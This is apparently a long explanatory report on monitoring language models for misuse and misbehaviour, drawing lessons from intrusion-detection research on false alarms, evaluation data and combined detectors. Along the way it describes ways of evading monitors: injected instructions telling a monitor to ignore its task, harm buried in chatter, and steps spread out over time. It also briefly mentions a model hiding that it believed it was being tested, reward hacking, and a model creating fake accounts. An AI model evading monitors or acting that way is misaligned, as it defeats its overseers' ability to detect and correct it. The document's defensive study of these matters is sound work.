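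Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 for *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Most had used or designed machine-learning tools. Participants valued these tools for finding subtle patterns that nobody could write a rule for. Their main objection was false positives. One manager said that customers annoyed by the rate would throw a tool out immediately. Participants were more forgiving of missed attacks, because every tool misses some and another tool may catch them.

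This attitude is understandable, but it gives developers a poor incentive. Staff see every false positive but may never learn about a missed attack, so a monitor that rarely fires can keep their trust for years without detecting much.

The same manager compared machine learning to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Rules had the advantage that an analyst could trace an alarm back to the rule that caused it. But Mink and colleagues found that rules were not always easier to interpret, especially complex rules written by someone else. At the manager's company, analysts often had to find the person who wrote a rule and ask what it meant.

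This is a problem for GAVEL's plan to share rules between organisations, because the author may work at a different organisation from the reviewer. GAVEL's example texts help, since a reviewer unsure what "building trust" covers can read some of them. They show what the element's author intended, although the detector may have learned something slightly different.

Participants wanted explanations both to check whether the tool was working correctly and to understand the event and decide what to do. Mink and colleagues conclude that existing explanation methods mostly help with checking the tool. A list of the features that made a program look like malware helps an engineer debug the detector, but it doesn't show an analyst how the program got in or which other machines have it. Some participants also worried that explanations could overload or mislead them.

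### The semantic gap

In 2010, Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between a detector's results and the reports an operator needs to make decisions. If an alarm shows only that a computer's web traffic did not match its normal profile, someone still has to find out what happened, whether it did any harm, and whether the organisation's policy allows it.

An analyst starts with more information when investigating a signature alarm than when investigating an anomaly alarm. When Snort's rule 498 fires, the analyst knows which string crossed the network and has a short list of explanations to check. But a signature alert named "malware.binary" leaves nearly as many questions open as an unexplained anomaly. The information attached to an alarm matters more than whether a rule or an anomaly detector raised it, although useful information is easier to attach to a rule's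 alarm.

When a language model monitor raises an alarm, the reviewer can usually read the conversation, which is much easier to judge than captured network traffic. A reviewer can recognise a blackmail letter, for example, without a diagram of the customer's network. But activations are harder to interpret than traffic, because no specification describes them. How well a reviewer can judge an alarm therefore depends largely on whether the problem is visible in the text.

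Suppose a user gets a model to write a text message that appears to come from a bank, and two monitors raise an alarm. GAVEL shows the reviewer the phishing rule, with the words "tap the link below" marked as an instruction to click. A distance-based detector shows a squared distance of, say, 4,500, where harmless conversations average 4,096. The reviewer can check the GAVEL alarm in seconds. For the other alarm, the reviewer has to read the whole conversation and may still not be sure that the bank message caused it, because the conversation might also be unusual for being in Swahili.

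An engineer can make a distance more informative in several ways:

- Computing it separately for each token shows where in the conversation it rises.
- Showing the nearest trusted examples lets the reviewer compare the flagged conversation with normal ones. "Similar examples" was one of the four kinds of explanation that Mink and colleagues discussed with practitioners.
- Splitting the distance into directions shows which ones contribute most. In the earlier example with 4,096 independent activations, the largest deviation in a harmless case is usually around four standard deviations. A shift of six along one of those directions would stand out in a sorted list, even though it adds less than 1 percent to the total.

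The direction at the top of that list still has no name. The engineer can find other saved conversations that score high on it and try to see what they have in common. This takes time, but later alarms can include the result.

A detector that met Christiano's goal of recognising when a model produces an output for abnormal reasons would raise alarms about outputs that look normal, such as the predicted picture of the diamond in his vault example. A reviewer would find very little in the text to confirm such an alarm, and this problem gets worse as the detector finds subtler anomalies.

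### Whether a readable label is the right one

Rozenfeld and colleagues criticise existing activation monitors for flagging, say, "hate speech" without indicating which words were responsible. They argue that GAVEL lets people see why a rule fired. This is true of the rule's logic, but the name of an element can be easy to read without faithfully describing what the detector responded to.

The words marked in an alarm may not have caused it, because the attention outputs that GAVEL's detector reads also carry information from earlier tokens. For example, "tap the link below" could set off an element because the user mentioned a scam three messages earlier, while the same words in a newsletter might not.

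The operator can rerun the conversation, so a reviewer can test whether the element responds to harmful meaning. It should switch off when the marked words are replaced with harmless ones in the same style, and stay on when the vocabulary changes but the meaning doesn't. The probes in Wang and colleagues' experiments would have failed the first test, since most requests still set them off after the harmful words were gone. A reviewer who read only the original alarms would have found a harmful request behind each one and concluded that the probes worked.

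If the text plainly contains a threat, it hardly matters in that case whether the detector found it for the right reason, but an unfaithful label does more damage when nothing in the text looks wrong. Suppose deception occurs in 1 in 10,000 conversations, and an element meant to detect it misfires in 1 in 1,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one in ten of its alarms are then correct. A reviewer who reads "deceiving the user" above an innocent-looking reply should, without other evidence, assume that the label is probably wrong. This is hard to do when the label is in plain English with 0.97 next to it.

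Moosmann's experiment suggests that some reviewers would copy the label into their report. A distance score gives them no explanation to copy, but that isn't enough reason to prefer it, because most reviewers with little time would probably close the alarm. A better approach is to show the label with its past record, for example that reviewers confirmed 40 of its last 500 alarms.

### Who would receive the alarms

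At an AI company, most alarms probably go first to another program, which refuses the request or passes the conversation to a slower classifier. People are needed when the decision affects an account or when the model's own behaviour is in question. Staff who enforce the company's usage policies would handle misuse. If a model seems to be deceiving its testers, the engineers and researchers who ran the test can judge better, because they know what the model was supposed to do.

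The staff who handle misuse would be like analysts at a company that monitors other organisations' networks. They would see conversations from thousands of businesses but know little about each one, such as whether it trains employees to recognise phishing or sells drop tables. Privacy commitments may also prevent them from reading full conversations, much as encryption prevents analysts from inspecting traffic. A business that runs an open model on its own computers has fewer users to understand and can ask them directly, but may have nobody assigned to investigate alarms.

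Having people review every alarm is impractical. Moosmann's participants had five minutes per case. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 8,000 daily alarms in the earlier GAVEL example would take 84 people working eight hours a day.

Those reviewers would also make mistakes. If the Windows case was a false alarm, Moosmann's participants recognised 19 of 24 true alarms and wrongly accepted 5 of 48 false ones. Suppose the reviewers did equally well on 95 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones. They would confirm about 75 of the harmful conversations and more than 800 of the harmless ones, so only about one in twelve confirmed cases would be harmful. Conversations may well be easier to judge than network logs, but human review doesn't remove the need for a low false alarm rate.

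### Letting a language model sort the alarms

A language model could examine the alarms before people do. Anthropic's second-stage classifier already does something similar with the exchanges its probe passes on. A more capable model could also gather the context an investigator needs, such as the account's earlier conversations, the operator's instructions and similar past cases. Moosmann's participants had trouble with this kind of work.

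Security staff have mixed feelings about automation. In Kokulu's interviews, 78 percent of the managers who answered the question thought that their centre had too little automation, but only a third of the analysts agreed. One analyst complained that managers cared more about automation than about the work and were getting lower quality as a result. Several of Mink's participants were wary of letting a learned system respond to attacks on its own. The centre in Moosmann's study had no AI tools in operation, and the researchers did not allow any during the exercise. Of the 12 analysts, five used AI but felt unsafe doing so, and seven did not use it.

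These views are weak evidence of how well current models would do the job. Moosmann's method would be a good way to find out, because it scores the decision and the explanation separately. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any decision, right or wrong, so good writing is no evidence that the model has found the cause. A well-written explanation could persuade a reviewer who might have questioned a score alone.

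Mistakes are also hard to notice once a model closes alarms by itself. Suppose it closes 7,900 alarms a day and five of them were real. If staff check 100 of the closed alarms at random, the chance that they find even one of the five is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{5}{7900}\right)^{100}\approx 0.06$$

or 6 percent. They would learn more by secretly adding 100 conversations that they know to be harmful and counting how many the model closes. At the same error rate it would close about five of them.

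The model also has to read text written by the person under suspicion. A user who expects a review can write that the conversation is part of an authorised security test, or address instructions to the model. Only four of Mink's 18 participants named resistance to deliberate attacks as an important factor in choosing a tool. This resistance should matter more for a model that selects which alarms people see, because an attacker who can fool that model doesn't need to avoid the detector.

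## How detectors are tested, and what the tests can show

Every published detection rate or false alarm rate depends on the test data as well as the detector. Researchers in intrusion detection learned this from two large evaluations in the late 1990s. Their recordings became the field's standard test data, and a detector that read only one byte of each packet later scored well on them.

### A simulated air force base

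MIT's Lincoln Laboratory ran the evaluations for DARPA in 1998 and 1999. It built an isolated network to represent a fictional air force base. Software simulated hundreds of programmers, secretaries and managers who sent email, browsed the web and logged in to other computers, and a few real machines stood in for thousands. The laboratory then attacked the network and recorded the traffic. Using a simulation allowed it to attack without disrupting a working base and share the recordings without exposing anyone's email.

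*The 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, by Lippmann, Haines and colleagues, reports a test of 18 intrusion detectors from eight research groups. The groups received three weeks of data for training and tuning, then two weeks of unlabelled test data with about 200 attacks. With at most ten false alarms a day, the best detector for each category of attack caught an average of 72 percent of old attacks but only 19 percent of new ones.

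Detection fell similarly in the 1998 round, from roughly 80 percent of old attacks to below 25 percent of new ones, but only for attacks that disable a service and attacks that give an outsider access to a machine. In the other two categories, scans and attempts by ordinary users to gain administrator rights, the best systems caught more than 60 percent of both old and new attacks. Holm's later test of Snort fits the same pattern.

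The detectors missed attacks for fairly mundane reasons. New attacks had no rules of their own and didn't match the existing ones. Slow scans stayed below the thresholds in the rules for scans. Some detectors ignored the protocol that an attack used.

In the same evaluation, an anomaly detector that modelled sequences of system calls caught all 11 attacks in which a user of a Solaris machine tried to gain administrator rights, and so did two rule-based systems. This shows that an anomaly detector could match good rules on suitable data, but the 11 attacks were of only four types.

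### What was wrong with the data

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), McHugh objected that Lincoln Laboratory had never shown that detectors would raise as many false alarms on its simulated traffic as on real traffic. Real networks carry malformed packets and sudden floods of data from badly written software, which can look like attacks. As far as he could tell, the simulation left these out.

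It also had very little traffic. On four days he sampled, the average was between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, compared with about 500 for a single university building with about 100 workstations. The evaluation reported false alarms per day, so the same detectors could have raised ten or more times as many on a busier network. The mix of attacks was also unrealistic. In 1998 there were 114 attempts to gain administrator rights and only 64 scans, although scans are by far the most common hostile activity on real networks.

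Lippmann and colleagues similarly warned about the low false alarm rates, which they attributed partly to the light, steady traffic. McHugh accepted the result that the detectors were very poor at finding new attacks, because it hardly depended on the background traffic.

Mahoney and Chan (2003), in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*, showed how easily a detector could exploit the simulation. Their detector checked one byte of each packet that opened a connection. It recorded which of the 256 possible values occurred in training and raised an alarm at any other value. Using the third byte of the sender's address, it caught 79 of 177 attacks (45 percent) with 43 false alarms. The top four systems in the official evaluation had caught between 40 and 55 percent of the attacks they were designed for.

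Mahoney and Chan then mixed in real traffic from a university server, and the same detector raised no alarms. In the simulation, only 29 outside addresses had opened connections during the two attack-free weeks they examined. The real server had received connections from 24,924 addresses, so all 256 values of the byte had presumably already appeared, leaving no new value to trigger an alarm.

The "time to live" field, a counter that drops by one each time a router forwards a packet, also distinguished attacks from normal traffic. The laboratory had generated the two on different machines, so the counter was usually one lower for attacks, and a detector could separate them using that difference alone.

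Such flaws can inflate detection rates and hide false alarms. If they affected the 19 percent figure for new attacks, the true figure was probably lower.

The flaws also spread to a second data set, a table of connections derived from the 1998 recordings and used in the KDD Cup '99 data-mining contest. Machine learning researchers continued to use it for years. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, asked them to stop and encouraged reviewers to mark down papers that relied on it alone. He thought the original recordings could still show whether a detector caught attacks, but that any false alarm figure from them was meaningless. Sommer and Paxson concluded in 2010 that neither data set should be used for serious evaluation.

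Lippmann and Haines also wrote a wider review with Mell, Hu and others, *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems*. It acknowledged that the field had no comprehensive and scientifically rigorous way to test a detector.

These problems also occur with newer data. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. The pitfalls include unrepresentative samples, wrong labels, test data that influence the design, and features that predict the label only by accident. They also include weak baselines, misleading performance measures, neglect of the base rate, testing only in the laboratory, and testing only against attackers who don't adapt.

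### The same faults in language model experiments

Software generated GAVEL's test dialogues, as it did the DARPA traffic. Using GPT-4.1 to write both the misuse dialogues and the harmless ones was a good decision, because a detector can't identify the misuse by authorship alone, as it could identify DARPA attacks by the time-to-live field. But GPT-4.1's scams may be more predictable than real ones, and its harmless dialogues are probably tidier than real users' messages.

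GAVEL's false alarm rates were near zero on its own test dialogues but higher on UltraChat. Language models wrote both sides of UltraChat's conversations, and DialogSum consists largely of dialogues from teaching material and exams for learners of English. Neither collection records real people using a chatbot, so the rate on live traffic could be higher or lower than on either.

The test data may also have influenced the design. Rozenfeld and colleagues chose the layers that GAVEL reads by comparing detection and false alarm rates on their misuse categories. If they used the same dialogues for the final test, the published rates are slightly too good. They also chose the categories, wrote the rules and had the test dialogues written, so the rules fit the test better than they would misuse that someone else had picked.

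Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL against attempts at evasion. They buried harmful content in harmless chatter, inserted instructions telling the monitor to ignore its task, and had a language model rewrite conversations to make the harm less obvious. With the added chatter, the share of misuse that GPT-4 detected by reading the text fell to 12 percent for delusion and 15 percent for election content. GAVEL still detected more than 85 percent in every category.

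This is good evidence that tricks aimed at a text reader don't automatically fool an activation monitor. But none of the tricks targeted GAVEL, and Rozenfeld and colleagues leave for future work attacks that avoid triggering its elements. The 1999 evaluation had a similar limitation. Lincoln Laboratory designed stealthy attacks to get past the previous year's network monitors. Detectors that read a Solaris machine's own audit log still caught such attacks, but nobody had designed the attacks to fool those detectors.

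In the quirky-model experiments, a name was an accidental clue. EleutherAI's first detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original data, where every name was Alice or Bob.

Johnston and colleagues ran a Mahalanobis detector on Mistral with the two original names and with the larger set of 32. With 32 names, its scores were the same or worse on every data set except modular addition, and many were much worse. The exception is not very reassuring, because modular addition is where Mistral failed to learn a different way of answering for Bob.

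Using more names reduces the problem but may not remove it. During fine-tuning, the models saw all 32 names and had to learn which group each belonged to. A detector could therefore respond to the model's recognition of a Bob-like name without detecting that the model is using an unreliable rule of thumb. Wang and colleagues' probes may have used a similar shortcut when they appeared to distinguish questions from instructions. More varied data exposed the problem in each of these cases, as real traffic did for Mahoney and Chan's detector.

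### Two detectors with the same AUROC

Suppose detector A is a rule that fires on 80 percent of harmful conversations and on no harmless ones. When it doesn't fire, it can't rank conversations, so those comparisons are ties and count as half. Its AUROC is

$$0.8\times 1 + 0.2\times 0.5 = 0.9$$

Detector B is an anomaly detector that gives every harmful conversation a fairly high score. However, a fifth of harmless conversations are also unusual, and their scores have the same distribution as those of the harmful ones. A harmful conversation therefore outranks 80 percent of harmless ones for certain and the rest half the time, so B's AUROC is also 0.9. The two detectors perform very differently in use:

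| False alarm rate allowed | Harmful conversations A catches | Harmful conversations B catches |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 80% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 20% | 80% | 100% |

If 100 of a million daily conversations are harmful and about 100 false alarms a day are allowed, detector A catches 80 harmful conversations a day, while detector B catches one every 20 days. B would be the better choice only as a first stage that can pass on a fifth of the traffic for further checking.

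AUROC also puts yes-or-no detectors at a disadvantage. A rule with detection rate $D$ and false alarm rate $F$ gives a single point on the ROC curve. Joining this point to the two corners with straight lines gives an area of

$$\frac{1 + D - F}{2}$$

McHugh doubted that these lines were valid, because a pattern matcher has no threshold that can be adjusted to move along them. Several systems in the GAVEL comparison seem to have received AUROCs calculated from such lines. On phishing, OpenAI's moderation tool had a false alarm rate of zero and an AUROC of 0.86. Judging from its other scores, it caught about 72 percent of the phishing. The classifier with one label per kind of misuse flagged 35 percent of the harmless dialogues and had an AUROC of 0.89.

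The classifier has the higher AUROC, but the moderation tool is probably better for an operator who can't tolerate many false alarms, unless the classifier still catches most phishing at a much stricter threshold. The quirky-model results are mostly AUROCs, so they can show whether activations contain a signal, but not how useful a detector would be at a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. To measure that usefulness, a test should report the detection rate at the false alarm rate the operator can accept.

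### How many conversations a test needs

Very low false alarm rates are also hard to measure. If a detector's true false alarm rate is $F$, the chance that it raises no alarm on $n$ independent harmless conversations is $(1-F)^n$. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of $F$ at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-F)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A test with no false alarms in 500 conversations shows only that the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.6 percent. At a million conversations a day, that could still mean up to 6,000 false alarms a day. In GAVEL's results, a rate printed as zero could stand for two false alarms in 500, which would raise the limit to about 1.3 percent.

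It takes about 30,000 conversations without a false alarm to show that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 if one false alarm occurs. These numbers assume that the conversations are independent. Five hundred dialogues that one model wrote from similar instructions are likely to repeat the same situations and phrases, so they provide less evidence than 500 conversations with different people.

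Detection rates have the same problem. The anomaly detector that caught all 11 attacks on Solaris could have had a true detection rate as low as 76 percent, even if the attacks had been independent. The 1999 comparison of old and new attacks included only 45 new ones. That was enough to establish a drop from 72 to 19 percent, but a test of that size could easily miss a real difference of ten percentage points between two detectors. A test with separate cases for each detector would need about 290 harmful cases per detector to reliably distinguish detection rates of 20 and 30 percent. Running both detectors on the same cases may reduce that number.

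### Where AI developers have an advantage

The developer of a popular chatbot can collect 30,000 conversations in under an hour. If harmful conversations are rare, reviewers can estimate the false alarm rate by reading only the conversations that raise an alarm, which would be about 30 if 1 in 1,000 does. The developer can also meet McHugh's demand for validation more easily, by running the same detector on synthetic and real conversations and publishing both alarm rates. This would show whether the synthetic conversations are a fair substitute for real ones.

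Developers can also have language models write thousands of attacks, and can replay each one with a single detail changed. This would expose an accidental clue such as Alice's name, because changing the name should not trigger an alarm if the model still answers by the same method.

If language models write all the misuse in a test and people write all the harmless conversations, a detector can learn to recognise machine-written prompts instead of misuse. Mahoney and Chan avoided the equivalent problem by adding real traffic to the simulated background rather than replacing it. A test for language models should include harmless conversations written by both people and models, and real misuse where possible.

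Privacy limits the data available for testing as much as it did in 1998. Companies can't freely publish their users' conversations, so outside researchers often rely on synthetic or donated ones. Deleting names doesn't solve this, since a conversation about someone's illness or employer can still identify them.

Confirmed cases of serious misbehaviour by models are also rare. A developer could search for missed cases by reading conversations that raised no alarm, but at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 conversations to find one, even if the monitor had missed every case. Planted misbehaviour, like simulated attacks, is only a partial substitute for real cases.

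### What a fair comparison would contain

A comparison of rules and anomaly detection should use the same activations from the same model for both, and give their developers the same amount of time. The rule writers would receive examples of known misuse, and the anomaly detector would be trained on harmless traffic recorded before a fixed date. Both would then be tested on later traffic with their thresholds unchanged. Ideally, that traffic would include a period after users' habits have shifted.

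The test would also need other detectors for comparison. An ordinary probe, trained on known misuse and closely related harmless examples, would show whether combining elements into rules is worth the trouble. A language model that reads the text would show whether monitoring activations is worth the trouble. The test should include a crude detector too, such as one that only counts words or measures the length of the conversation. If it does well, the test data probably contain an accidental clue.

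People who haven't seen the rules should choose the new misuse after the rules are final. Results should be reported separately for new wording, new combinations of known elements and new kinds of behaviour, because an average over all three could favour either strategy depending on the mix. Every detector should be tested and scored on every case. In 1999 the evaluators didn't count misses on attacks that a system's developers had said it wasn't designed to detect. This was reasonable for research prototypes, but here it would hide the main advantage people claim for anomaly detection, that nobody has to list the attacks in advance.

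Testers should hold all detectors to the same limit on false alarms, counted per conversation, and list benign triggers separately so that readers can apply their own definition of a false alarm. They should also test each detector against attackers who know how it works, and give the attackers the same amount of time for each detector.

The experiments on language models meet only some of these conditions. The GAVEL comparison had no anomaly detector, and the quirky-model experiments had no rules. Chen and colleagues compared anomaly detectors with probes, but on kinds of harm that were in the probes' training data. Despite its faults, the 1999 evaluation had a design that came closer to meeting the conditions, because it tested both strategies on attacks missing from the training data and allowed both the same number of false alarms.

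## Using rules and anomaly detection together

Rules miss attacks that nobody has described, and anomaly detectors raise too many false alarms, so people have proposed using both. Axelsson traces the idea to 1988, when Halme and Kahn, and separately Lunt, suggested that the two methods together could detect a wider range of violations. But simply running two detectors side by side can leave an operator worse off than running one.

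### Alarming on either or on both

Suppose a rule monitor catches 90 percent of known kinds of misuse and 20 percent of novel kinds, with a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 harmless conversations. An anomaly detector catches 50 percent of both, with a false alarm on 1 in 100. (All these numbers are invented.) If the detectors make their mistakes independently, a system that raises an alarm when either one fires catches

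$$1-0.1\times 0.5 = 0.95 \quad\text{of known cases and}\quad 1-0.8\times 0.5 = 0.60 \quad\text{of novel ones.}$$

If a system requires both to fire, the combined rate is the product of the two rates instead. The table also shows the results for a million conversations a day, of which 90 are known misuse and 10 are novel misuse.

| Alarm when | Known caught | Novel caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day |
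|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The rules fire | 90% | 20% | 0.01% | 83 | 100 |
| The anomaly detector fires | 50% | 50% | 1% | 50 | 9,999 |
| Either fires | 95% | 60% | 1.01% | 91.5 | 10,098 |
| Both fire | 45% | 10% | 0.0001% | 41.5 | 1 |

Compared with the rules alone, alarming on either adds 8.5 real alarms a day and about 10,000 false ones. That is nearly 1,200 false alarms for each additional real one, or 98 hours of review at five minutes per alarm. Requiring both removes almost all the false alarms, but the system then misses nine out of ten novel cases, which were the reason for buying an anomaly detector. (Two-stage filtering has the same weakness if its first stage misses much.)

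Independence is an optimistic assumption. If the anomaly detector catches only known cases that the rules also catch, raising an alarm when either one fires still catches only 90 percent of known cases. And if the same odd conversations cause false alarms in both, requiring both to fire could leave the false alarm rate at 1 in 10,000, the same as with the rules alone. In the quirky-model experiments, Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same data sets. Their correlations compare average performance, not individual alarms, but they are a reason to combine detectors that use different kinds of data.

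### Adding up weak evidence

A system with more than two signals can do better than either of these arrangements. Suppose three independent detectors each catch 60 percent of bad cases and misfire on 1 percent of harmless ones. If the system raises an alarm when at least two of them fire, it catches about 65 percent of bad cases and misfires on about 0.03 percent of harmless ones.

Gu, Porras and colleagues, in *BotHunter*, built such a system to find bots, infected machines that an attacker controls remotely. An infection usually takes several steps. The attacker scans for a vulnerable machine and breaks into it, then the machine downloads the rest of the malicious program, contacts the attacker's server and starts scanning for new victims. Many of these steps also occur in normal use, so no single one proves much. BotHunter collects evidence for each machine over a few minutes, using 1,383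 Snort rules and two anomaly detectors. One looks for unusual patterns of scanning, and the other for data whose byte sequences differ from normal traffic. Each kind of evidence has a weight:

| Evidence | Detected by | Weight |
|---|---|---:|
| Incoming scan | Anomaly detector | 0.09 |
| Break-in attempt | Rules | 0.28 |
| Break-in attempt | Anomaly detector | 0.09 |
| Download of a program | Rules | 0.34 |
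| Contact with the attacker's server | Rules | 0.34 |
| Outgoing scan | Anomaly detector and a few rules | 0.34 |

When Gu and colleagues calibrated the weights, nearly all harmless patterns scored below 0.6 and nearly all infections scored above 0.65. If the rules detect a break-in attempt and then a download, the score is just over 0.62, which is inconclusive. Unusual bytes in the break-in raise it to 0.72. An alarm from the byte anomaly detector can therefore settle an inconclusive case, though it counts for a third as much as an alarm from a rule.

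On a university network, the detectors produced 2,563,402 warnings in four months, more than 20,000 a day. BotHunter turned these into 98 reports, fewer than one a day. Gu and colleagues conservatively treated all 98 as false alarms, and 60 of them came from traffic with a file server and a mail server. Precision may therefore have been very low, but this hardly matters with so few reports to check. In a separate test on decoy machines, BotHunter detected 1,920 of 2,019 infections, or 95 percent, although the infections were fairly similar to one another.

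The results provide less evidence about the value of anomaly detection. In a laboratory test with ten bots, the byte detector flagged a break-in only when a Snort rule flagged it too. The bots came from well-known families, which gave the rules an advantage, and the test couldn't show whether the byte detector would help with an unfamiliar bot.

This approach suits AI agents well because an agent's run also consists of many steps. A monitor could combine an alarm from a deception probe, unusual activations, an attempt to change a log and a connection to an unfamiliar website. Requiring different kinds of evidence also addresses a weakness of counting alarms per account. A crime writer may set off the same rule every day, but those alarms alone would not trigger a report. However, an attacker who knows the system can spread the steps out. One slow infection in the laboratory outlasted BotHunter's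 four-minute window, and BotHunter split it into two reports. It still detected the bot, but a longer pause between steps could have prevented detection.

### Making normal narrower

*Anomaly Detection of Web-based Attacks* (Kruegel and Vigna, 2003) describes a detector that reduced false alarms in a different way. It builds a separate profile for each program on a web server and for each parameter the program accepts, such as a user name, instead of modeling web traffic in general. It learns from the first 1,000 requests to a program, then scores new ones on six properties, including a parameter's length, its mix of characters and the order in which parameters appear.

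For length, the detector uses Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. If past values have mean length $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability of a deviation at least as large as that of a new value with length $l$ is at most

$$p(l) = \frac{\sigma^2}{(l-\mu)^2}$$

If user names average 8 characters with a standard deviation of 2, the bound is 0.25 for a name with 12 characters and about 0.0001 for one with 200. The bound is loose, so only extreme lengths look suspicious. The detector raises an alarm if any one parameter scores above its threshold, which stops an attacker from hiding a malicious value among many normal ones.

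Kruegel and Vigna ran the detector on logs from Google and two universities:

| Web server | False alarm rate | False alarms a day |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 0.042% | 4,944 |
| University of California, Santa Barbara | 0.065% | 0.01 |
| Technical University, Vienna | 0.021% | 1.89 |

It also caught all 11 attacks that they inserted into the Vienna data and, in a separate test with a Microsoft web server, the Code Red worm. The Vienna server could have used this detector as it was. For Google, they suggested that one or two full-time employees could look through the alarms, but two people working eight hours would have about 12 seconds for each alarm. Nearly half of Google's false alarms came from search terms that were extremely long or contained unprintable characters. The search box accepts any text, so normal input is harder to define for it than for any other parameter.

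A chatbot's prompt can contain almost anything, like the search box, but parts of an agent's work are more predictable, like a user name. An operator could keep a separate baseline for each tool an agent uses and score only the activations at the tokens where the model writes a call to that tool. Suppose some misbehaviour shifts the activations by six units along one direction. Harmless activations have a standard deviation of 1 within a single task, but the averages for different tasks have a standard deviation of 5. Measured against a baseline for that task, the shift is six standard deviations. A baseline for all tasks together has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2+5^2}\approx 5.1$, so the same shift is only 1.2 standard deviations.

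Anomaly detection can fail even with a narrow baseline. Each quirky-model data set covered a single kind of question, and some detectors still did no better than chance. The operator also needs enough trusted data for every baseline, has to collect it again after each model update, and can't monitor anything the baselines don't cover.

### Listing what is allowed

Specification-based detection is a third strategy, in which an engineer writes down what a program may do and the detector flags anything else. A specification for a mail program might let it read mailboxes and write to its own queue but not change the password file. The specification is explicit, like a signature, but it can also catch new attacks, as an anomaly detector can. Unlike a learned baseline, it describes what the program is supposed to do. A legitimate action that happens once a year therefore raises no alarm if the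 specification includes it, and an attack can't come to count as normal by appearing in training data. However, someone has to know the program well enough to write the specification. Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt applied the idea to security-critical programs in 1997.

Software can write some of the rules. In *Boosting Web Intrusion Detection Systems by Inferring Positive Signatures*, Bolzoni and Etalle divide a web application's parameters into regular and irregular ones. For the regular ones, their system Sphinx infers a pattern that describes valid input. The pattern for a date field, for example, might accept only two digits, a slash, two digits, a slash and four digits. They report fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than the best earlier systems. The division is sensible because no useful pattern describes everything a person might type into a comment box.

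Such a specification would be hard to write for activations. Nobody knows what most of the numbers mean, so the specification would have to use named elements like GAVEL's. An operator could specify that a refund assistant may discuss payment tools and personal information and may ask the user to provide something, and that any other element triggers an alarm. This would catch a refund assistant that makes threats, but it would miss behavior that no element covers, because the detector would report nothing. System calls don't have this problem, since everything a program can ask the operating system to do is on a fixed list. For activations, detecting behavior outside the named elements would require an anomaly detector.

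A specification works better for an agent's actions than for its activations, because commands, file names and recipients are documented and an operator can list the permitted ones. In the AISI incident, a specification that forbade creating accounts on outside services would have flagged the fake accounts without any evidence about the model's intentions. Activation monitors would then only have to catch cases where the model takes permitted actions for the wrong reasons.

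### From strange cases to new rules

An operator can use an anomaly detector to pick a fixed number of the strangest conversations for people to review later, rather than to raise alarms. The operator can then turn what the reviewers find into rules. The reviewers' workload stays the same even if the traffic changes.

In the invented example, the rules miss 17 of the 100 harmful conversations each day. If the anomaly scores follow bell curves of equal width, the 50 conversations with the highest scores each day would include about one of these 17. Reviewing 50 random conversations a day instead would find one about every three years. Real scores have more extreme values than a bell curve, so the top 50 would probably be less useful than this. They might consist of damaged files, random characters and rare languages.

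Grouping similar cases lets a reviewer deal with them together. In *Using Generalization and Characterization Techniques in the Anomaly-based Detection of Web Attacks*, Robertson, Vigna and colleagues proposed generalising from individual anomalies because anomaly detectors raise many false alarms and give little information about the type of attack. Rules can also remove harmless oddities that reviewers have already explained. Kruegel and Vigna suggested this use of signatures for Google's alarms.

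Once a reviewer confirms a new kind of misuse, an engineer can search saved conversations for more examples and collect harmless ones that resemble them. The engineer then trains a probe or adds a GAVEL element, and checks the new rule's false alarm rate on old traffic before switching it on. Language models can draft much of this. Goodfire's researchers followed some of these steps when they found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it. Unlike a reviewer with 50 strange conversations, they already knew what behaviour they were looking for.

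Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are good at this kind of search even though they often disappoint as detectors. In one evaluation they cite, covering 113 classification tasks, classifiers did no better with sparse autoencoder features than with the activations themselves. This makes sense because the features are an imperfect reconstruction of the activations and can't contain more information. In that test, though, someone had named each concept in advance. Peng and colleagues say the advantage of sparse autoencoders is that they produce a list of candidate concepts when nobody knows which one matters. In another study they cite, researchers used such features to find that people rating a model's answers for training often preferred toxic ones.

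An unreliable feature also does less damage in discovery than in detection. Once someone has described the concept in words, people or a language model can label the data for it directly, without the feature, and the labels will show whether the feature was misleading. A feature used as a monitor isn't checked this way, so every error becomes a missed case or a false alarm.

Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the most important problems may involve known concepts, and that the division between known and unknown may be too neat, since some newer results with known concepts are positive. Their approach is also harder to apply to monitoring because their examples start with something to explain. Researchers can look for concepts that predict how many people click on a headline, but an operator has no labels for misbehaviour that nobody has noticed. The operator could use a substitute, such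 as user complaints, a high anomaly score or the difference between two versions of a model. Comparing versions seems the most promising, because an update is a likely time for new misbehaviour to appear and both versions can answer the same prompts.

Another discovery tool describes activations in ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to turn an activation vector into text and another to turn the text back into the vector. More accurate reconstruction requires text that carries more information about the vector. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked these findings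 with other methods.

### What developers monitor now

Large AI companies already use activation monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Activation probes are the first layer, followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally people. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic.

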